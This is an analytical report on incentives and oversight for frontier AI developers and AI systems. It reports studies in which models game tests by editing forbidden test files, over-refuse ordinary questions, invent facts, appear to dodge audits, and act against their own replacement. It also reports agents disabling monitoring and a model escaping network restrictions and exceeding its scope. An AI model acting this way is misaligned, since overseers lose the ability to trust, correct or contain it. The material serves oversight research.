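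Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. The insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and needed a government rescue in 2008. Thomas reports that cyber insurers failed for decades to make their clients more secure, and that their recent progress came mostly from basic measures such as installing software updates promptly. Mandatory insurance would probably stop the worst practices at a frontier developer, but it would be less useful for deciding what best practice should be.

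### Industry bodies and government examiners

Thomas prefers the American system for supervising stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds. FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. For AI, Congress could create a supervising agency and require developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Every major developer except xAI already belonged to it in April.

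A compulsory body would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, and its rules would bind all competitors at once. It could hire at market salaries and change minor rules immediately, subject to later review by the agency. But an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. Thomas proposes balancing them with independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. The members would still share an interest in rules that are cheap to follow, and each would know that the companies it voted to punish might later vote on its own case.

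*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes the scheme closest to the Gujarat experiment. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Once there were enough private verifiers, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer once. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A large gap between the two assessments would prompt a review.

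The blueprint would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. In the earlier calculation, capping each client at 10% of profits would reduce the necessary risk of losing a licence from 25% to 10%. But there are so few large developers that verifiers would struggle to find ten clients of similar size. ARI would withdraw verifiers' protection from lawsuits once their work became the main safeguard.

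Government examiners need money and expertise, and ARI expects workload to become a problem before competence does. That seems plausible, given how small the EU's AI Office is. In Bova et al.'s model, a government regulator as good at detection as private auditors deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were low. Private auditors avoided this because they could not earn enough in those cases to keep investing. That advantage matters much less when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because excessive caution is then a small loss to society by comparison.

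### Reviewers who depend on access

Many evaluators have no licence and no legal right to see a model. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes safety assessments by external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An evaluator that receives too little time or information can accept the terms or decline the work.

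An evaluator that agrees to a hurried test can mislead the public. Suppose 30% of new models have a serious flaw, a full test finds 60% of these flaws and a hurried one finds 20%. A model that passes the full test still has a 15% chance of a serious flaw, while one that passes the hurried test has a 26% chance. Customers who hear only that an independent evaluator tested the model will probably assume the lower risk.

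An evaluator also loses something by walking away, because even a hurried test finds something. Suppose it values limited access at 2 a year and full access at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 20 today. If it leaves and the developer gives in, it gets nothing this year and full access from next year, which is worth 54 today. Leaving is therefore worthwhile only if the developer has more than a 37% chance of giving in. If the evaluator also earned a fee worth 1 a year from the developer, that chance would have to exceed 48%. Evaluators that take no money from developers can therefore threaten to leave more credibly.

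A developer is less likely to give in to an evaluator's threat to refuse a review if another evaluator will accept the developer's terms. Evaluators could strengthen their position by agreeing to refuse anything less than a set minimum, such as four weeks with the version the developer intends to release. The threat also works better when customers or the law require an independent report.

Publishing the limits of a test is often better than withdrawing from it, because the evaluator keeps its access and readers learn how far to trust the result. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers' verifiers to describe any material limit on what they could see. It would also give the verifiers a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, backed by daily fines. In the separate yearly audit, however, a developer could restrict note-taking under its security rules, which would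 make the auditor's work hard to check later.

An evaluator that leaves should be able to say why, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent this. By contrast, when the financial auditor of a US-listed company resigns, the company must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The company must also ask the auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with that account. A similar rule for AI developers would make it much harder to quietly replace a strict reviewer.

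## Applying rewards and threats to AI systems

A developer threatened with a fine can change its AI systems' instructions, their resources and permissions, or how it trains the next version. These changes work differently, although people describe all three as incentives.

| What people call an incentive | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a prompt | "Your bonus depends on the quality of your work" | The text the model reads |
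| An allocation | A larger computing budget, or permission to send email | What the system can do |
| A training reward | A higher score for answers that admit uncertainty | How the model tends to behave afterwards |

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary rewards and penalties can work on AI systems, because they appeal to a self-interest that an AI system may not have. He adds that harm from AI systems often comes from a lack of competence, which a bonus cannot fix. Su's test of whether an incentive is real is whether it changes what the system can do, what it receives or what it believes, since it can affect the system only in these ways. A promised bonus that the system can never spend changes its beliefs at most.

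### Threats and promises in a prompt

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether warnings and pressure change how AI models behave on work they cannot finish honestly. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a program that recognizes palindromes while ignoring capital letters and punctuation, but one test passed only if the program rejected a famous palindrome that contains both. They instructed the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote its program to pass the faulty one.

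Five models tried every task under six conditions, for a total of 600 attempts. Some prompts described repeated failure and criticism, and others threatened the model with shutdown. Half of the prompts also said that a human auditor would review every file change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

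Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting these data. Pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor notice seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.093 for both).

Ozer and Nti then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, so these results are only suggestive. Among the three models that cheated, repeated criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it almost unchanged at 67%. The auditor notice clearly affected only one of the three. Ozer and Nti later ran two more models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the notice had a much stronger effect on Kimi.

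| Model | Cheating without the auditor notice | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The warning in the prompt changed the reasoning that some models write before they act, even when it didn't change what they did. DeepSeek's reasoning considered the chance of detection in 18% of its cheating attempts without the warning and 53% with it. Qwen's did so in 17% and 62%, but neither model cheated less when warned. In one attempt, Qwen edited the forbidden test file after reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". A reviewer shouldn't count a warning in a prompt as a safeguard unless tests show that it changes what that model does.

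An instruction that mentioned no reward or penalty worked far better. Ozer and Nti ran 280 more attempts with all seven models, using a prompt that said the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, told the models to leave the faulty test failing, and said that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No model cheated, whereas the five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the matching attempts. Because the prompt added all three parts at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Most of the cheating probably came from conflicting instructions, and a penalty is a poor way to fix those.

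Operators can't foresee every conflict, though, and the models often failed to explain unforeseen ones. In the 467 attempts in which they cheated, the models recognized the conflict in their reasoning 97% of the time, but only 30% of their reports explained it clearly. Asking a model in advance how it would behave doesn't help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it.

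### When a stated penalty changes the answer

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that a penalty stated in a prompt can reduce lying if it outweighs what a model could gain by lying. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings. In one setting, two models split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them, so a model could get more by exaggerating. The researchers then subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 tokens for lying. At 250 tokens, a lie always lost more than it could gain, and the five models that write out their reasoning before answering almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, doesn't write out its reasoning first, and its lying barely changed.

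In four other settings, the prompt only stressed a goal the model already had, for example by telling it how the company would measure its performance. The average response to these verbal incentives was between 0.01 and 0.08 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.25 for the token penalty and 0.18 for a setting with a winner and a loser. Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives have no effect unless something in the task backs them up.

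That conclusion is a little too strong, because the settings differ in other ways and the paper warns that response sizes aren't directly comparable between them. The averages also hide differences between models. In one of the four settings, where the model sorted a manager's email and had a hidden instruction to play down certain topics, the average response was 0.08, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 scored about 0.2 each and the other four models all scored below 0.05.

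Even the token penalty applied only within a game, and no model gained or lost anything it could use afterwards. The penalty seems to have worked because the model's task was to end up with as many tokens as possible. A threat unrelated to the task, such as a fine on the model's developer, would probably have much less effect.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried more emotional wording in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large set of varied tasks, each preceded by one of ten short messages. One message promised $1,000 for success, and others threatened punishment or appealed to guilt. Another AI model graded the answers.

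Discouraging messages reliably made the answers shorter and worse. The effects of encouraging messages varied by model. The most consistent of these was a threat of losing money, which improved effort and performance more than a promise of gaining money in four of the five models. People also tend to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so the models may have learned this pattern from human writing.

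The discouraging messages are also hard to interpret as incentives. One said there was "no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could treat as a request to do less. Nahum and colleagues found that models also reported feeling more motivated after the encouraging messages, but higher reported motivation did not reliably lead to better work. An operator who chose prompts based on the model's reported motivation would often choose the wrong one.

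### Resources and permissions

An operator can reward an AI system with more computing time, a better model to run on, or permission to take actions that it would otherwise have to leave to a person. Su compared giving such rewards with using persuasive wording in 240 live runs, using 60 tasks with answers that a computer could check.

Half of the runs included a message that the system's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. Separately, half of the runs used a cheap model with one attempt at each task. The other half sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger reasoning budget, checked every answer and allowed one retry after a failure.

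| Condition | Success with neutral wording | Success with persuasive wording | Cost per task, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, one attempt | 90% | 87% | 0.82 |
| More resources and a retry | 100% | 100% | 3.96 |

The wording had no detectable effect (p = 0.62 with the cheap model). The extra resources helped only on the hardest tasks, which involved finding a free slot in several people's calendars. With neutral wording, success on those rose from 9 of 15 tasks to all 15. The cheap model already solved everything else, which left little room for improvement, so the result for wording rules out only a large effect.

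The experiment doesn't show that AI systems work harder for resources. It supplied a stronger model and a second attempt, which will solve more problems whether or not anything motivates the system. Su defines an incentive as something that depends on verified results, but here the extra resources depended only on the task's value. The result fits Kolt's point that many failures come from a lack of competence.

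The option with extra resources also cost 4.8 times as much as the cheap one. Su calculates that at this price it would be better value only if the cheap option succeeded less than 21% of the time. That calculation counts the value of successes but not any damage from failures, so the extra reliability could easily be worth the money for a task such as changing a hospital's drug orders.

Su also simulated a full scheme in which an agent earns bonuses, larger budgets and wider permissions through verified work. Over 3,000 simulated tasks, it produced 16.7 units of value for each unit of cost, against 7.1 for a fixed setup. Paying a bonus based on the agent's own unchecked claims left the success rate almost unchanged at about 55% and cost more than the work was worth. But the simulated agent chose its effort by a formula that included bonuses and future rewards, so the simulation assumes that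 AI systems respond to rewards in this way and doesn't test whether they do.

Permissions are useful even if they don't motivate the system. In the scheme, a new agent may only read files and messages. As it builds up a verified record, it gains permission to write drafts, then send messages, then run programs. A person must always approve spending money or deleting things. A system that may only write drafts can't email a customer, by mistake or deliberately. The operator has to enforce the limit in the software that carries out actions, because the system may not follow a limit that appears only in the prompt.

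### Future rewards and a lasting identity

Exclusion threatens a developer's future profits, but an AI system that begins every task with no memory or record has nothing similar to lose. Su argues that future rewards matter to an AI system only if it has a lasting identity, such as an account, a memory and a history that carry over from one task to the next.

In Su's model, an agent can work carefully or carelessly and gets a bonus for each success that the operator verifies. After a verified failure it never gets another bonus. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the operator checks half of the results. Careful work succeeds 90% of the time and costs the agent 3, while careless work succeeds 60% of the time and costs 1. The average payoffs per task are:

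- Careful: 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 3 = 1.5
- Careless: 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2

An agent that considers only the current task will be careless. According to Su, one that also values later tasks will be careful if

discount factor ≥ (careless payoff − careful payoff) / careless payoff

which is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. An agent that loses its identity after every task has a discount factor of zero, so it falls short.

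The formula sets the required discount factor too low, because it assumes that careless work always ends the bonuses and careful work never does. In the example, a check exposes a failure in 20% of careless tasks and 5% of careful ones. With those probabilities, careful work is the agent's better choice only if its discount factor is at least 0.71. The table repeats both calculations for other rates of checking.

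| Share of results the operator checks | Discount factor needed, by Su's formula | Discount factor needed if only exposed failures end the bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 |

Both columns support Su's main point that a long relationship can partly make up for weak checking. Su also writes that no bonus, however large, could make an agent without a future work hard when checks are imperfect, but this is false in the model. With half of the results checked, raising the bonus from 10 to just over 13.3 would make careful work worthwhile without any future rewards. A lasting identity lets the operator pay a smaller bonus, but it isn't essential.

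Su's live experiment did not test any of this. In the simulation, removing the reward for long service changed the return by only 0.1%. Su says this is because the simulated bonus was already large enough to make careful work worthwhile, and that the theory still needs a test with weaker checks and smaller bonuses.

Nobody knows what discount factor to assume for a real AI system, or whether such a system has a stable one. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The models were patient at first. At a discount rate in the middle of their initial range, $100 in 100 days is worth about $91 today. Adding a sentence about being under pressure multiplied the average rate by 2.8 in a new conversation, and by 12.6 when the model had already answered the same questions. Those increases would cut the $91 to $78 and $44.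 Ozer and Nti think a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The models received no money either way, so an operator could not safely base a system of deferred rewards on such figures.

### Rewards during training

During training, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense, which doesn't require the model to know about the reward or want it.

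Researchers applied their inspection game to two AI models that they trained together, starting from a coding model with 7 billion parameters. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, either tries to write a test that the program will fail or accepts the program. Ordinary tests then show whether the program was correct. The researchers valued a correct answer at 1, an error that the auditor caught at 0.5, declining at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected error at −1.

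As in the inspection game, heavier penalties for the solver weaken the auditor's reason to look for errors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a controller that chose one of eight reward schemes after each of 80 rounds, favouring those that had produced good outcomes. The share of answers that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, whereas it stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. Changing the rewards therefore cut errors by 52% compared with the best alternative.

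The improvement was smaller on a different set of programming problems, where 57% of the answers were wrong, against 84% with fixed rewards. This 32% reduction came partly from the solver declining far more often, and it solved fewer problems than the solver with fixed rewards. In another version, with no auditor and a reward for declining, the solver learned to decline almost everything. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

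The scores often come from another AI model that the developer has trained to predict what people prefer. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show how closely a model's behaviour follows what such a grader rewards. They trained small models with one of two graders, neither of which could check facts. One grader gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. The other rewarded signs of diligence. Models trained with the second grader invented facts much less often but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

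The trained models scored much higher with their own graders, but more accurate graders did not confirm 41% to 66% of the gain. In a separate test that only picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the unconfirmed share fell from 42% to 17% when the graders were trained on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000. Graders also gave slightly higher scores to models built from the same base model as their own, but sharing a base model did not make the graders easier to exploit. A reviewer should therefore ask what a developer's graders can verify before asking whether they are related to the model.

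### Frequent checks and rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues also tested whether frequent small penalties or rare large ones work better in training. They audited a random share of the model's answers, replaced the cheap grader's score with an accurate one, and subtracted a fine if the cheap score had been much too high. The chance of an audit multiplied by the size of the fine was the same in every version, so in Becker's account of deterrence, an offender who considers only the average penalty would respond equally to all of them.

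| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Judges preferred the trained model 3.9 percentage points more often for every tenfold increase in the chance of an audit (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits were barely better than none. The fine itself seems to have helped, because auditing 5% of answers and only correcting the score, without a fine, gave a preference rate of 68.0%.

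This is probably because a rare, enormous fine makes a few answers dominate each adjustment to the model, so the training signal becomes erratic. This explanation does not require any particular attitude to risk, which is the deciding factor in Becker's account. The result is therefore evidence about how to train an AI model, but provides little evidence about how to fine the company that makes it.

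Audits that targeted suspicious answers were about as effective per audit as random ones. They checked an answer whenever two graders disagreed about it by more than a set threshold. During training, more answers exceeded the threshold, and the audited share grew from the intended 5% to 8.2%. Wang and colleagues also found about 4% more answers than expected just below the threshold, which suggests that the model was learning to avoid audits. The evidence is weak, because the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

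These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and larger models may behave differently. A reviewer can't set a developer's training rewards, but it can ask what share of training answers the developer checked accurately and whether the developer chose those answers at random.

### The risk of giving a system something to protect

An AI system that values its own future has a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt objects more generally that giving an AI system self-interest so that it responds to rewards would create conflicts of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Su applies this objection to survival and accepts that a sufficiently capable system could learn to protect its continued operation.

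In the example where the operator checks half of the results, suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and works carefully. Its future payoffs are then worth about 9.3 to it today. The threat to end the bonuses works because the agent values these payoffs, but the agent would also lose them if the operator replaced it with a better system. In this model, it would gain by spending anything less than 9.3 to prevent the replacement. An agent with no stake in the future would have no such reason to prevent it.

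Ozer and Nti cite simulated tests in which some models acted against operators who planned to replace them. In their own hypothetical dilemmas, one model also behaved worse under threat. DeepSeek, when asked to assume human impulses, chose an improper shortcut in 25% of cases without pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown. This was role-play, and the same threat did not increase cheating on the programming tasks.

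Su responds by proposing limits on what a system can do to protect itself. New agents have few permissions, and the operator relies on several outside checks instead of the agent's own reports. The operator can also erase the agent's record at any time without its agreement. The system would still have a motive to protect itself, so these measures work only if the controls hold, and OpenAI has already found agents inside the company disabling their monitoring. Su accepts that the measures would not correct a system with the wrong goals, and recommends a separate requirement that the system accept correction.

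It would be simpler not to make rewards depend on the system's survival. In these experiments, little would have been lost. The shutdown threat did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks, and rewards for long service added almost nothing in Su's simulation. Clear instructions, enforced permissions and frequent checks during training don't require a system to care about its future.

Long-term rewards are easiest to justify when the operator can rarely check a task, because the immediate bonus is then too weak to motivate careful work. But an operator that rarely checks is also the least likely to notice a system protecting itself, so it would usually do better to pay for more checks. In the example, checking just over two-thirds of the results makes the immediate bonus strong enough, even for an agent with no future rewards to gain.

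## Checking whether the incentives changed behaviour

A developer that tests its models for longer after a new rule may be responding to the rule, a recent accident, its customers or a rival. To judge a review scheme, evaluators have to estimate what the developer would have done without it, which is much easier if they start collecting evidence before the scheme begins.

### Recording conduct before the rule starts

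Developers often adjust before a rule takes effect. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it came into force, so a baseline taken that December would already include some of its effects. Intervals between dated events are good measures, such as the weeks between the end of training and release, or the days between an incident and its disclosure. The reviewer should keep its own copies of the records and use the same definitions throughout.

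Incident counts are harder to compare. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents a year and notices a quarter of them, so it reports 10. After the rule takes effect, it has 24 and notices three-quarters, so it reports 18. Reported incidents have risen by 80% while real ones have fallen by 40%.

OpenAI's incident figures for 2026 are probably hard to compare across the year. In August the company extended its monitoring to cover all training and evaluation with tools for its stronger models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The earlier monitoring had missed some of those runs, so a rise in reported incidents after August could mean only that the company was detecting more of them. If it kept the old logs, it could run the new detectors over them to compare the two periods.

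A reviewer can also compare two searches to estimate how many incidents both missed. If the developer's monitoring finds 20 incidents and an independent evaluator finds 15, with 10 on both lists, the monitoring caught two-thirds of what the evaluator found. The estimated total is then 30. The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same kinds of incident.

### Comparing developers inside and outside the rule

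Suppose average testing time rises from six weeks to nine at companies that a rule covers, and from four weeks to six at companies it doesn't. The second group suggests that testing would have grown by two weeks anyway, so the rule added about one week, not three.

Comparing changes in a group covered by a rule with changes in a group outside it measures the rule's effect only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the rule didn't affect the outsiders. The second condition often fails, as it did when press releases about one workplace led others nearby to improve. The first fails when companies choose their own group. Meta may have refused to sign the EU's code of practice because it planned to do less, and it must obey the AI Act anyway, so comparing it with the signatories reveals little about the Act's effect.

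Differing start dates can help show whether a law changed behaviour, but less so when every state regulates the same few companies. New York will start enforcing its law a year after California, but a developer that sells one model across the country won't test it separately for New York. Comparing the dates on which different duties begin is more useful. Illinois will require outside audits a year after its other duties start, so a change in early 2028 would suggest that the audits caused it.

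The EU began requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data a year before the Commission could fine them for not doing so. Mondaq reported that when the first formal requests went out, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks, though the Commission counted about twenty. If most of them publish within a few months, the requests and the threat of fines will probably have persuaded them to, after the requirement alone had failed.

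A reviewer can also set the start dates itself. With twenty companies to audit, it could pick ten at random to go first and compare the two groups after a year. Because no company chose its date, a large difference would be fairly good evidence that audits work.

### Companies just below a threshold

Suppose a reviewer sorts new models into bands by the computing power used to train them and finds 10, 9 and 8 models in the bands approaching SB 53's threshold. On that trend, the reviewer would expect 7 in the band just below the threshold and 6 in the band just above. If the reviewer instead finds 12 and 1, about five developers have probably responded to the law's incentives by stopping short of the threshold to escape review.

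Reported figures can cluster just under a limit even when companies haven't changed their conduct. Auditors in Gujarat often invented pollution readings just below the legal limit. If measuring again shows that the true figures cluster too, companies have changed their conduct; otherwise they have changed only their reports. Clustering also makes comparisons between companies just above and just below a threshold unreliable, because some of those below it chose to be there.

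### Announced and unannounced checks

A reviewer can measure how much good conduct depends on advance notice by choosing at random which checks to announce. If the reviewer finds 2 breaches in 100 announced checks and 12 in 100 unannounced ones, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points.

 

Ozer and Nti tested AI models with and without an auditor notice, and one model cheated less than half as often with the notice. A reviewer could make a similar comparison by testing a developer's model through both ordinary customer accounts and the access the developer gives evaluators.

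The rarer breaches are, the more checks it takes to find one. If 5% of records breach the rule, a randomly chosen record has a 95% chance of being compliant, and the chance that 59 are all compliant is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Checking 59 records therefore gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

| Share of records that breach the rule | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
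|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |

If the checker recognises only half the breaches it sees, the required sample rises from 59 records to 119. The sample must also come from a complete list, because a developer that supplies the list can leave out the worst records.

Showing that a rule reduced breaches takes many records. A reviewer would need about 900 from before the rule and 900 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 5% to 2.5%.

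### A handful of frontier developers

Suppose a rule covers two of five frontier developers, and those two improve the most. There are ten ways to pick two developers from five, so this would happen one time in ten even if the rule did nothing. No result from such a comparison could meet the usual 5% standard of evidence.

The developers also influence each other by hiring each other's staff, and they react to the same accidents and answer to the same governments. Counting every model and training run gives a reviewer more data about each company, but it doesn't separate the effect of a new rule from that of a scandal in the same month. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to look at how the company made its decision, using minutes, emails and release criteria written before the test results came in.

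### OpenAI's training pauses

Sam Altman said the July Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

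OpenAI mentioned no regulator, but a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason not to. Staff published their letter calling for a slowdown in July, the EU gained its power to fine on 2 August, and OpenAI reached its finding about Astra on 7 August. These possible causes came so close together that we can't tell from the date of the pause which one mattered. The new safeguards required a lot of computing power, since monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. This suggests that the change was real, whatever prompted it.

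Anthropic faced the same EU powers but did not pause at first. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, however, Anthropic had made temporary changes to its own pace, which made it less useful as a comparison. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictable pauses would also be easier to evaluate, because outsiders could check whether a company stopped when its own rule required it to.

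The second pause allows a small check of this kind. On 20 September a research model got round OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August it had said staff should pause activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, so it seems to have missed that target by about two hours.

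OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety statement. The system helps only after someone gives the order, and much of the September delay may have come before then. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Evaluators with access to OpenAI's systems could verify that directly.

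### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests but was better at finishing difficult tasks.

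OpenAI called off the GPT-6.1 Astra launch eight days after the September escape and a day before its developer conference. It was under pressure from regulators and from public calls to slow down, but it also had a commercial reason, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the company would keep refining the underlying model, so it gave up less than it would have by cancelling the model entirely.

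OpenAI's earlier decisions could show whether its standard had risen. If it had released models with similar results on the same two tests before 2026, something had made it stricter, but if it had always held such models back, the shelving was normal practice that happened to become public. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If those documents included pass marks set in advance, outsiders could judge the next decision much more easily.

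### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay.

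Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. It had listed on the stock market 11 days earlier, the Commission was examining its models' escapes, and Amodei was proposing legislation in the same essay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the evaluator METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Investors didn't punish the company for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

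Outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining changed its schedule. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether the company might have moved on to later training stages as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. An evaluator could check more reliably by seeing the original schedule, the gaps between earlier pretraining runs and how the company used its computers during the pause. Amodei has also promised to extend the pause if safety progress is inadequate by January, but outsiders could verify that he kept this promise only if Anthropic wrote down beforehand what counts as adequate.

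Amodei offers his own evidence that reputation works. He asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in the claim. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

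### Scores on the White House commitments

The broadest evidence covers promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using what it had published by the end of 2024.

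Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The first companies to sign also outscored the second group, 69% to 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case signing may have changed little.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that doesn't protect them. Companies could also score points without doing anything. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies whose models don't generate audio or images passed automatically.

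Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time. If each said yes about half the time, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, so the scores are less reliable than 76% suggests. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in one place and 100% in another.

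The scores also have no baseline from before the commitments, so they can't show whether any company changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether it was new.

### Published frameworks and actual conduct

It is easier to show that a law has changed a company's documents than its conduct. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions from SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, so the laws plainly shaped it. But SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when the models escaped in July, and OpenAI extended its monitoring only afterwards. The law alone evidently hadn't produced that change, although fear of penalties may have helped once the escape was public.

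A company may also write one document for the regulator but follow a different one internally. The blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of this because it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. Having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, but a reviewer should ask staff which one they consult before a release.

Evaluators working inside the companies could provide better evidence. In November OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, data and staff. OpenAI said this supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but California had sued it the same week, which may also have influenced the decision. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its first results could serve as a baseline for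 later ones.

### Symptoms of a failing scheme

Some failures can be seen without a formal comparison. For example, if 10% of models deserved to fail, a competent reviewer would pass 29 in a row less than 5% of the time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
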